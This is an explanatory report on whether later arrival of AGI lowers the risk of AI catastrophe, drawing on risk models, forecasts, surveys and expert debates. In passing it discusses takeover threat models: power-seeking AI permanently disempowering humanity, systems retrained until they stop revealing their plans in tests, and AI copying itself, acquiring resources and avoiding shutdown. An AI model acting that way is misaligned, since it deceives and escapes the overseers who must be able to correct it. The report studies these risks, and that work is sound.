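# Do longer AGI timelines substantially lower the probability of AI catastrophe?

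## What longer timelines mean and how time enters the risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. Many researchers think that building it could end in disaster, but they disagree about whether a later arrival would make disaster less likely. If AGI arrives in 2060 instead of 2030, people will have had thirty more years to prepare. What would make the later arrival safer?

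Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It suggests that the later worlds would probably have more people and money in safety research, more knowledge and slower progress past human ability. It also gives a reason why later worlds could be more dangerous. Current systems learn first from human writing, which gives them a good grasp of human values to build on, but a system that arrives decades from now may come from a quite different method, such as learning from scratch to win strategy games. Longer timelines therefore change the risk only through developments like these, which may or may not happen.

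In this report, superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at virtually every intellectual task. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), writing on national security, use nearly the same definition. An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it could do otherwise. A timeline is the time from now until AGI arrives. Takeoff is the period from roughly AGI to superintelligence.

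### Four distinctions

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 10%. This is a risk by a date, and it combines the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 with the chance of catastrophe if it does, which is the risk given AGI. Say that the risk given AGI is 20% whenever it arrives, and that any catastrophe follows soon after. If AGI arrives in 2030, the risk by 2070 is also 20%. If AGI has only an even chance of arriving before 2070, the risk by 2070 drops to 10%, though AGI is exactly as dangerous as before. The other 10 points of risk fall after 2070. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI this century is a risk by a date.

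A long timeline is also different from a slow takeoff. AGI could arrive in 2060 and superintelligence six months later, which would leave people thirty extra years to prepare but only half a year to react. Or AGI could arrive in 2030 and superintelligence in 2040. Forethought expects long timelines and slow takeoffs to go together, for two reasons. AI will probably automate software improvement, the fastest route to better AI, before it automates chip design and production. And if each improvement is hard to get, both the time until AGI and the time from AGI to superintelligence will be longer. There can be exceptions to this tendency, and forecasters track timelines and takeoff speed separately, as in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

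The effect of longer timelines on risk also depends on why AGI comes late. It might arrive in 2060 because the problem turned out to be hard, or because governments delayed it from 2035. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses separate variables for the time until AGI becomes technically possible and for any pause that people then choose. The difference matters when someone compares early and late worlds to estimate the benefit of delay. If AGI is late because every step is difficult, takeoff will probably be slow too, and part of the late world's safety comes from that difficulty. A treaty would not make the steps any harder, so even if worlds with late AGI are safer, delaying AGI on purpose might not provide the same safety. A deliberate pause may also have dangers of its own.

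Finally, AI risk is only part of total existential risk, the chance that any catastrophe destroys humanity's future. If AGI is on course for 2060 but an engineered pandemic kills everyone in 2045, AI has done no harm, but an aligned superintelligence in 2030 might have prevented the pandemic. Someone who wants to minimize only AI risk can always ask for more time, because they don't have to count the other catastrophes that could happen during the wait and that total risk includes.

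### State risk and step risk

Writers on the subject account for time with a distinction from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk is the danger of being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit by 2030 than by 2029 unless someone deflects it. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The standard example is the creation of superintelligence. Waiting lowers a step risk only if people use the time to make the step safer.

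*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of takeoff, treats AI as posing both state risk and step risk. State risk accumulates each month that a capable model is in use, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions, while each advance to a stronger model adds step risk. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, which increases state risk and leaves step risk unchanged unless safety research improves in the meantime.

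*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) applies the distinction to the choice between early and late superintelligence. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about fifty years. He compares this with Ord's estimates of other risks, which are about 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks together and about 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war and climate change. These state risks add up to roughly 0.003% a year, about 300 times smaller than the yearly gain from alignment research. McAleese concludes that if humanity faced no other risks, it could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

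The case for delay also depends on the risks from other new technologies. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century and gives similar odds to unforeseen dangers. McAleese adds these up to about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Such risks are the best argument for hurrying, because an aligned superintelligence that comes first can help humanity through the other transitions. If superintelligence comes last, humanity must survive all of them unaided and then face AI as well. But hurrying also leaves less time for alignment research. McAleese's general rule is that delay tends to lower total risk when AI risk is large compared with the other risks, and to raise it when AI risk is small.

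McAleese defends his guesses by noting that existential risks differ by orders of magnitude, so rough figures are enough. This defense works for the state risks, where his estimates could be off by a factor of a hundred and waiting would still be the right choice. It is much weaker once risks from the other technologies are included. Spread evenly over a century, an 8% risk is a little over 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of his assumed gain from alignment research. A tenfold error would use up nearly all of that margin.

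One reason to think the risk of waiting is higher than Ord's figures imply is rather speculative. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, relays an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the absence of visible alien civilizations. None of the roughly 10^22 detectable stars shows signs of a civilization that has spread through space, so some stage before that point must be almost impassable. If that stage lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway AI, because an AI that spread through space would be visible too. Dangers that come before such an AI would then deserve more weight. But the barrier may just as well lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of life.

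Forethought's more concrete worry is that the years just before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous, because early AI could make engineered pandemics easier and great powers may fight over who gets there first. Averaging risk over a century would hide this peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that once risky technology exists, the risk continues even if development stops. Faster development can then lower cumulative risk by bringing protective technology sooner and making societies rich enough to pay more for safety.

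### A model of waiting

In 2021 Binder put the trade-off into a formula. The model assumes that people can build superintelligence whenever they choose. If it is aligned, all other existential risk ends. If it is not, humanity goes extinct. Three numbers go in: the yearly background risk d, the step risk r0 if people build superintelligence today, and the rate of safety progress k, which is the fraction by which the step risk falls per year of waiting. After a wait of T years,

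chance of a good outcome = exp(−dT) × (1 − r0 × exp(−kT)).

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The first factor is the chance of surviving T years of background risk, and the second is the chance that the step then goes well.

Let r be the step risk at a given moment, so the chance of success is 1 − r. Waiting a little longer puts that chance at risk at the rate d, for a loss of d × (1 − r), but it also reduces the step risk at the rate k, for a gain of k × r. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the loss, which is true when r is greater than d/(k + d).

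Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, close to the sum of Ord's non-AI risks spread over a century, and the step risk starts at 20%. Building superintelligence immediately then has an 80% chance of success.

| Rate of safety progress (k) | Chance of success after 10 years | After 30 years | Waiting pays while step risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 92% | 96% | 1% |
| 1% a year | 81% | 83% | 9% |
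| Zero | 79% | 78% | Never pays |

AGI arrives thirty years later in one of the two worlds described at the start than in the other. If k is 10%, those extra years cut the total risk by four-fifths. If k is 1%, they cut it by less than three percentage points, and if k is zero, they raise it slightly. These differences come entirely from k, because the background risk and the starting risk are the same in every row.

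Whether delay helps is therefore a separate question from how much it helps. With these inputs, some delay is worthwhile once k exceeds 0.4% a year, which is a low threshold, but the benefit can be too small to notice. A higher k also doesn't always favor a longer delay. The best delay is about 79 years when k is 1%, 30 years when it is 10%, and only five when it is 100%, because by then there is little step risk left to remove. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his own model, where very fast and very slow safety progress both favor an earlier launch.

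k may not be positive, either. If today's methods are unusually safe and later ones replace them, the step risk could grow with time. A rise of 1% a year would lower the chance of success after ten years to 77%.

The background risk also depends on whose survival counts. Binder noted that a government afraid of its own destruction might put d nearer to 1% a year than 0.1%. With k at 10%, it would then stop waiting once the step risk fell to 9%, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until it fell to 1%. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the standpoint of people now alive, who have on average about forty years left. Ordinary deaths then count against delay. Putting a yearly loss of one in forty into Binder's formula, again with k at 10%, raises the threshold to 20%, and in the worked example there would be no reason to wait. This explains much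 of why Bostrom favors fairly short delays. He says in a note to the paper that he set aside the question of which timing minimizes existential risk.

Nobody has measured k, as Gan stresses, and the working guesses are very far apart. McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year, from a start of 50%, is a relative fall of 2% in the first year. Gan fitted his scenario to the AI Futures Project's judgments. In it, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger from a given model every 2.9 months, a relative fall of about 94% in a year.

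The second figure assumes enormous effort, which reveals a weakness in treating k as a property of time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, describes a scenario in which a laboratory moves computing power from its customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, without delaying any capability. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. The scenario is built on judgments, so these numbers don't establish the actual risk, but they show how a short timeline with a great deal of safety work could be safer than a long one with little.

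The smooth exponential decline in Binder's formula is an assumption too. McAleese assumed a straight line, and the choice matters over long periods. A risk that starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a year reaches zero after fifty years. If it instead falls by 2% of its current level each year, it begins at the same pace but is still 18% by then. Some researchers reject gradual decline and expect the risk to stay high until someone solves alignment. Bostrom expects progress in phases: moderate before AGI exists, very rapid for some weeks or months once researchers can study the real system, still fast for about a year, and then slower and slower. If he is right, a year added just after AGI becomes possible is worth considerably more than a year added before it, and most of the thirty years between 2030 and 2060 would be the less valuable kind.

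## What forecasts and surveys say about timelines and risk

Many people have estimated AI risk, and some of their estimates show how much they expect more time to reduce that risk. Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress, so these estimates are judgments. They are most useful for showing which beliefs a high or low estimate depends on.

### Carlsmith's estimate and its reviewers

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, circulated the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would allow them to do. AGI would probably fit this description, so Carlsmith's timelines are roughly timelines for AGI. He divided the risk into six claims about what will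 happen by 2070.

| Claim | Probability, if the claims above it hold |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
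| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, but the reviewers used the original numbers.

Timelines affect only the top row, so halving the chance of AGI by 2070 would halve Carlsmith's estimate of the risk by 2070 without making AGI any safer. Certainty that AGI will arrive by 2070 would raise his estimate only to about 8%, so most of his optimism comes from the other five claims. Each of those claims has a single probability for all arrival dates up to 2070, so the calculation can't show whether AGI would be safer in 2060 than in 2030.

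Carlsmith began publishing reviews of the report in December 2021, and most reviewers gave their own probabilities. They included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, philosopher David Wallace, Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team. Carlsmith added a review by another forecaster, Eli Lifland, in October 2022. Dividing a reviewer's overall risk estimate by the probability of AGI by 2070 gives a rough figure for the risk given AGI.

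| Reviewer | AGI by 2070 | Overall risk by 2070 | Overall risk divided by timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | Over 77% | About 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | About 84% |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% | About 46% |
| Wallace | 10% | 2% | About 20% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5% | About 8% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | About 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 2% | About 2% |

Soares and the engineer have almost the same timelines, but Soares's estimate of overall risk is nearly forty times higher. Wallace thinks AGI by 2070 is unlikely, yet his estimate of the risk given AGI is more than twice Carlsmith's. If Soares adopted Carlsmith's timelines and kept his other views, his overall estimate would fall only to about 59%. Aschenbrenner listed longer timelines among his main objections to the report, but if he were certain of AGI by 2070, his estimate would rise only to 2%. Most of the disagreement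 is about how hard alignment is and whether people would correct failures in time.

The last column is approximate. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but his overall figure was 65%. He thinks breaking a prediction into many steps biases the result downward, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, and multiplying the probabilities compounds these small doubts. Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy. Using 44% would put Kokotajlo's estimate of the risk given AGI at about 57%.

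### What Soares said about time

In an appendix, Carlsmith also condensed the six claims into three, and Soares gave those three probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* says that most of Soares's remaining hope comes from having more time than he expects. This matches his probabilities, which leave a 23% chance of avoiding catastrophe by 2070, with 15 of those 23 percentage points coming from AGI not having arrived by then.

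That hope might only reflect the forecast's fixed end date, since a catastrophe after that date wouldn't count. Carlsmith therefore asked how Soares's numbers would change if AGI came after 2070. Soares replied that the odds would be much better, so he also thought that a later AGI would be safer.

Soares, who later joined Eliezer Yudkowsky in calling for a halt to AI development, cared much less about extra time at the end. He thought the endgame begins once AI can contribute significantly to AI research, and that how well prepared people are at that point matters far more to survival than whether the endgame lasts three months or three years. He expected developers to perform badly under pressure. They might retrain a dangerous system until it stopped revealing its plans in tests, or deploy an unsafe one because a rival state had already stolen and deployed a copy. On this view, people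 will fail if alignment takes longer than the gap between the first capable AGI and the first reckless deployment, even if alignment isn't extraordinarily hard.

Unlike Soares, Carlsmith thought researchers would by default have years to work with systems advanced enough to reveal the real problems, with growing help from AI tools. Bostrom similarly thought safety research moves fastest once the real system exists. If Soares is right, ten more years before AGI could help a great deal, and a slow takeoff would add little. If Carlsmith and Bostrom are right, many of the years before AGI contribute less to safety than a few years spent with nearly dangerous systems.

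### Risk by arrival date

Estimates of risk by 2070 combine early and late arrivals of AGI. In *Forecasting thread* (September 2022), Lifland asked for separate figures and said he knew of no earlier survey on how AI risk varies with timelines. A month later, the question appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus as *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). The table gives Lifland's figures and the Metaculus forecast as of November 2025.

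| AGI arrives | Lifland's probability of this date | Lifland's risk | Metaculus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 50% |
| 2025–2029 | 8% | 60% | 50% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | 55% | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 25% | 50% | 16% |
| 2060 or later (Metaculus: to 2099) | 38% | 45% | 15% |

Lifland reached his figures by asking how things might go well. His overall chance of success was about 50%, which he split into three parts:

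- **Alignment turns out to be fairly easy (10%).** Ordinary precautions are enough, so timelines hardly matter.
- **Hard technical work succeeds without much help from governments (20%).** More time allows more research and more researchers, although long timelines might also mean less time with powerful systems to study.
- **Technical work succeeds because governments and companies slow AI down (20%).** Lifland wasn't sure that longer timelines help here at all, since the leading developers might by then care less about alignment. He guessed that they help slightly, because a longer wait probably brings more warning shots, meaning AI failures that alarm people without destroying them.

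His verdict was that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount".

These figures imply rates of safety progress. Measured from the middle of each period, Lifland's risk estimate falls from 60% to 50% in a little over twenty years, a relative decline of about 0.8% a year. The Metaculus forecast falls from 50% to 16% over the same span, or about 5% a year, and then barely changes. In Binder's model, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, both rates would make waiting worthwhile at these levels of risk. But twenty extra years would reduce the risk by a sixth on Lifland's figures and by about two-thirds on Metaculus's.

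About forty readers of Lifland's thread added their own estimates. Their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was about 70% if AGI arrives in the late 2020s and about a third if it arrives after 2060. Kokotajlo's estimate fell from 90% to 50% with later arrival, and that of Katja Grace, who leads a large survey of AI researchers, fell from 12% to 4%. A few people's estimates rose, including one that went from 36% to 63%. These readers are not a representative sample, but most of them thought the risk would be lower if AGI arrived later, even though they disagreed enormously about how high it is.

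These numbers compare early and late arrivals of AGI whatever the cause, so they don't measure the benefit of a deliberate delay. The Metaculus forecasters also have weak incentives to be accurate, because the question closes in 2125 and nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting the end of humanity. Another Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), stood at 2% in late 2025. Both forecasts can be right if most catastrophes leave survivors or take longer than five years, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the results depend heavily on how the question is worded and who answers it.

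Lifland's timelines have since become much shorter. In 2022 he gave a 9% chance of AGI before 2030, and his median was around 2050. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks, a higher bar than AGI, before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

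If Lifland's 2022 figures for each period still held, moving all of his probability to the late 2020s would raise his overall risk from about 50% to 60%. He sounds more alarmed in his recent writing than a ten-point change would suggest. In the November update, he warns that companies are not on track to align such systems and urges an industry-wide pause. Earlier in the year, on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he described trying to write a happy ending for the scenario *AI 2027* that would still work if alignment took longer than a slowdown of two or three months. He and his coauthors couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. Their difficulty is relevant to the route to success that relies on governments and companies slowing down. If AGI arrives during a close race, a short timeline may increase the risk by more than the lost years of research would alone.

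### Do timelines explain who is worried?

If timelines were the main source of disagreement about risk, worried people and skeptics should expect AGI at different times. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023, in a study that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters (generalists with excellent records at predicting world events), and the other two were experts. For eight weeks the participants read, argued and looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, might change their minds.

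| Median forecast | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Powerful AI here means AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to AGI. The groups gave almost the same probability that it would arrive this century, but their estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170. Differences in when they expected it may explain part of the gap. Even so, a skeptic who became certain of powerful AI by 2100 would have little reason to change their 0.12% estimate of catastrophe by much.

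The dates for AI displacing humans, however, are four centuries apart. The skeptics evidently expected a very long interval between AI that can do most jobs and AI that dominates the world. Rosenberg and colleagues list the time until AI far exceeds people in all relevant domains as one of the main sources of disagreement. This disagreement is more about takeoff than about timelines to AGI. It may also be partly circular, since anyone who expects people to stay in control will give a late date for AI taking over.

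Even with their longer horizon, the skeptics saw a 30% chance over a thousand years of at least one very bad outcome, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being. They placed most of that risk after 2100. This category is much broader than existential catastrophe, which in the study meant extinction or a near-permanent collapse of the population or economy. Still, their forecasts show how a tiny risk by 2100 can accompany a large risk later.

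Eight weeks of debate barely changed either group's estimates. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers and the public starting to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not to longer timelines. One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

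A larger test comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and in journals. Its latest survey with results available as of January 2026 took place in October 2023 and included 2,778 researchers. They gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Yet the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was about 5% in both surveys. If these researchers believed that risk falls 5% with each year of delay, as Metaculus implies, a date 13 years earlier should have nearly doubled their estimate. With Lifland's 0.8%, the estimate would have risen only to about 5.5%, a change that would be hard to detect because many people answer in round numbers. The stable median is therefore evidence against a strong effect of timelines on researchers' risk estimates,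 but not against a weak one.

The Forecasting Research Institute has run monthly surveys since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. In one question, experts predicted which scenario their fellow panelists would later say best matched AI progress by 2030. On average, they expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The question was about the speed of progress, so the result can't show by itself whether experts who expect faster progress also expect more danger.

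### What pace people want

AI Impacts also asked researchers in 2023 what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress (5% much slower), 27% the current speed, and 38% faster progress (16% much faster). The researchers were therefore divided on whether slowing down would help, and they answered before three years of rapid progress.

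The American public favors a slower pace much more clearly. In a late September poll of 2,140 US adults, reported in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said at about the right pace. Majorities of both parties said too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). These answers don't measure how much safer people think slower progress would be. About eight in ten respondents wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, but about as many wanted it to protect workers, and people who fear losing their jobs may want AI to slow down whatever they think of the risk of catastrophe.

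## Whether extra time is enough without a solution to alignment

Extra years could make AGI safer if researchers used them to solve alignment, or if societies adapted to AI well enough to limit the damage from an alignment failure. Some people who expect no alignment solution in time also consider adaptation hopeless, so they think a later date alone would change little.

### The Hotz–Yudkowsky debate

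In August 2023, George Hotz, founder of the driver-assistance company Comma.ai, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on YouTube. Hotz accepted that AI could improve itself and that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. But he didn't believe that a system could go quickly from ordinary ability to overwhelming power inside a data center.

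He argued that progress will be slow and predictable, so people will have time to solve alignment and will know when to shut down dangerous systems. He added that politicians would reasonably want to know whether superintelligence was one year, ten years or a thousand years away before they acted.

Yudkowsky answered that the timing is much harder to predict than the outcome. He also thought disaster didn't require a sudden jump, because a large enough gap in ability is fatal however slowly it opens. For example, no group of people could beat the chess program Stockfish 15, even with unlimited practice at playing together. When Hotz said that time would let people solve alignment, Yudkowsky laughed. He said that AI progress wouldn't be that slow, and that the people he had seen working on alignment were not going to solve it.

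Hotz's argument requires both enough years to work on alignment and a decent chance that researchers solve it in that time. He spent most of the debate on the number of years. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a viewer's commentary, agrees with him that timelines matter but objects that he treated not knowing when AGI will arrive as evidence that it was decades away. Hotz said much less about why researchers would succeed. When the moderator asked why AIs that had used up easier resources wouldn't eventually turn on people, he called that a problem for future generations. Postponing the problem lowers the risk of catastrophe by a given date, but not the risk that it eventually happens.

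### How long would 16 doublings take?

The day after the debate, Hotz, who blogs as geohot, quantified "slow". He estimated that the world's machines had 2 zettaflops of computing power (a zettaflop is 10^21 operations per second) and that human brains had 160,000 in total. The machines' computing power would have to double about 16 times to match that. Since it was growing by about 0.5 zettaflops a year, he assumed it would double every four years, which would take 64 years and put the match in 2087.

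Measured growth has been far faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time of new AI computing capacity at nine months as of October 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, doubling about every seven and a half months.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Time for 16 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Hotz's assumption | 4 years | 64 years |
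| New AI capacity since 2024 | 9 months | 12 years |
| Total AI capacity in 2025 | 7.6 months | 10 years |

With a nine-month doubling time, Hotz's crossing point moves from 2087 to 2035. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* provides a newer starting point, counting AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. At roughly 10^15 operations per second each, they supply about 15 zettaflops, seven times Hotz's figure for all the machines on Earth combined. About 13 doublings would remain, which would take ten years and give a similar crossing point.

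Growth could easily slow, because sixteen doublings multiply computing power 65,000-fold, and chip factories and power plants may not keep up. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions grew about sixfold per year in 2023 but only 2.5-fold per year since. But Hotz's figure for humanity implies 20 petaflops per brain, which may be much too high. If the true figure is a hundred times lower, nearly seven fewer doublings are needed.

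Equal computing power doesn't mean equal ability, either. Hotz thought neither people nor machines had a clear advantage in working together. Yudkowsky thought humanity's total computing power was a misleading measure because billions of brains combine so badly. If he is right, machines could surpass humanity long before 2035. The calculation therefore can't be used to predict when superintelligence will arrive. But it removes Hotz's main reason for expecting many decades of warning, and such a large error about the growth rate supports Yudkowsky's remark that dates are hard to predict.

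### Adapting without a solution

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more developed case for optimism in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and spreading those products through the economy. The last step is slow, because organizations have to change how they work and because mistakes in hospitals or power grids are dangerous. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will see its failures while those are still local, and can correct them with audits, monitoring, limits on what a system may do, and laws about who pays for damage.

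On this view, safety comes from many imperfect defenses around each AI system, so nobody has to solve alignment once and for all before a deadline. Extra years strengthen those defenses even if the systems themselves remain unreliable.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to use the extra time more deliberately. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* proposed "d/acc" (the d stands mainly for defense, the rest for acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that make attack harder, such as air filtering and rapid vaccines against pandemics, secure software, and tools that help people check what they read. Better pandemic defenses would lower the background risk of waiting and also close off one way a hostile AI could kill people.

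Practice with weak systems may not prepare anyone for much stronger ones. A company that learns to catch a chatbot's errors is learning from a system that can't hide them well. Yudkowsky raised this objection in his debate with Hotz. When Hotz said humanity had survived worse than an engineered plague, Yudkowsky asked whether it had ever fought off waves of alien invasions. He compared people to planets and helpful AIs to moons, and said that no number of them together outweighs a sun. Slow adoption may not help much either if the danger arises inside a laboratory, where AI can speed up AI research before any hospital or power grid uses it.

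Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a laboratory can't easily avoid depending on the outside world, because much of the knowledge AI needs comes from real use and slow experiments. They also doubt that AI will far outperform people with good tools at the tasks that confer power. But in late 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several of the scenario's authors, and both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. So the adaptation argument relies on long timelines. It explains why decades of gradual progress might be safe, but gives little reassurance to someone who expects AGI in 2027.

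Buterin has moved in the same direction. In January 2025 he wrote that if AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, the world would have to slow down dangerous technologies as well as accelerate good ones. He still thinks pessimists underrate defense. Responding to *AI 2027* that July, he argued that if the strongest AI could transform the world's industry by 2030, the second strongest could surely fill buildings with sensors and air filters. That is a fair criticism of any scenario where only the attacker's technology improves. But his argument holds only if the defenders' AI is nearly as capable as the attacker's and stays on the defenders' side, and keeping it there is an alignment problem.

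### Waiting for a solution

According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay, and suggest that genetically enhanced people of extraordinary intelligence could help with the transition. MIRI's position is sometimes taken to be that nobody should ever build superintelligence, and their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calls for an international halt with no end date. The book's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* says it would be suicidal for developers to race ahead to avoid a compute overhang, "because we're too far from an alignment solution".

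Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, is less pessimistic about current research than Yudkowsky was in the debate. He wrote in 2025 that alignment work has more traction now, and he thinks slowing down would help.

Even someone who believes that only a solution counts has good reason to want more time. Suppose the risk given AGI is 90% until someone solves alignment and zero afterward, and let p be the chance of solving it in any given year. If developers build superintelligence after T years whether or not anyone has succeeded,

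expected risk = 90% × (1 − p)^T.

| Yearly chance of a solution (p) | Risk after 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89% | 87% | 86% |
| 2% | 74% | 49% | 33% |
| 5% | 54% | 19% | 7% |

If the risk starts at 90% and there is a 2% chance each year of solving alignment, ten extra years lower the expected risk by 16 percentage points, although in most cases alignment is still unsolved at the end. The expected risk follows the same curve as in Binder's model with safety progress of 2% a year, so believing that progress is all or nothing doesn't by itself make time less valuable. If the risk starts at 10%, the same decade lowers it by less than two points.

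A pessimist who says that extra time is nearly worthless has to believe that p is close to zero. Yudkowsky's remark about the people working on the problem suggests something like that value for the present field. MIRI's hopes for enhanced researchers make sense if p is that low, because decades with p at 0.1% would achieve little directly but could be worthwhile if they led to a time when p is 5%.

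The same numbers show why MIRI wants a halt with no end date. When p is 2%, a ten-year pause followed by a launch has a 26% chance of success. If people instead wait until alignment is solved, the only danger in this simple model is that another catastrophe comes first. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the solution comes first about 95% of the time. But the wait would average 50 years. The calculation also assumes that every government keeps to the halt and that researchers can tell a real solution from a false one. If they can't, part of the 90% risk remains.

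### Are later years worth more?

The analysis so far has treated every year as equally valuable, but alignment researchers may learn most from systems close to the dangerous ones. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, as one argument against slowing down, that if safety work goes best just before the risky system exists, the ideal plan may be to get as close as possible to building it, stop, and do the work there. Automated research strengthens this argument. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, starts from the premise that safety progress takes time and adds that AI able to do alignment research would help a lot.

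In 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, made the related argument that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later, because it uses up easy improvements that investors would otherwise rush to exploit. As a plausible example, he suggested that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring AGI forward by only half a year. Researchers would then lose a year with weaker systems and gain half a year with stronger ones, which is worthwhile only if time with the stronger systems is more than twice as valuable. Christiano said this effect offset much of the apparent harm of acceleration, but he didn't say it made acceleration good on balance.

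Bostrom uses illustrative scenarios to show how much more valuable time for safety work might be just after AGI is developed. Before AGI, safety work cuts the risk by 5% or 10% a year. Once researchers can study the real system and use its help, he expects a burst of progress, which he calls a safety windfall. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year. After that, progress returns to roughly its earlier pace for five years, then slows to 2% a year.

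The first 16 months after AGI would cut the risk nearly in half. Before AGI, the same reduction would take almost 13 years if the risk fell 5% a year, or about six years if it fell 10% a year. If these rates are right, a month just after AGI reduces the risk about as much as five to ten months before it.

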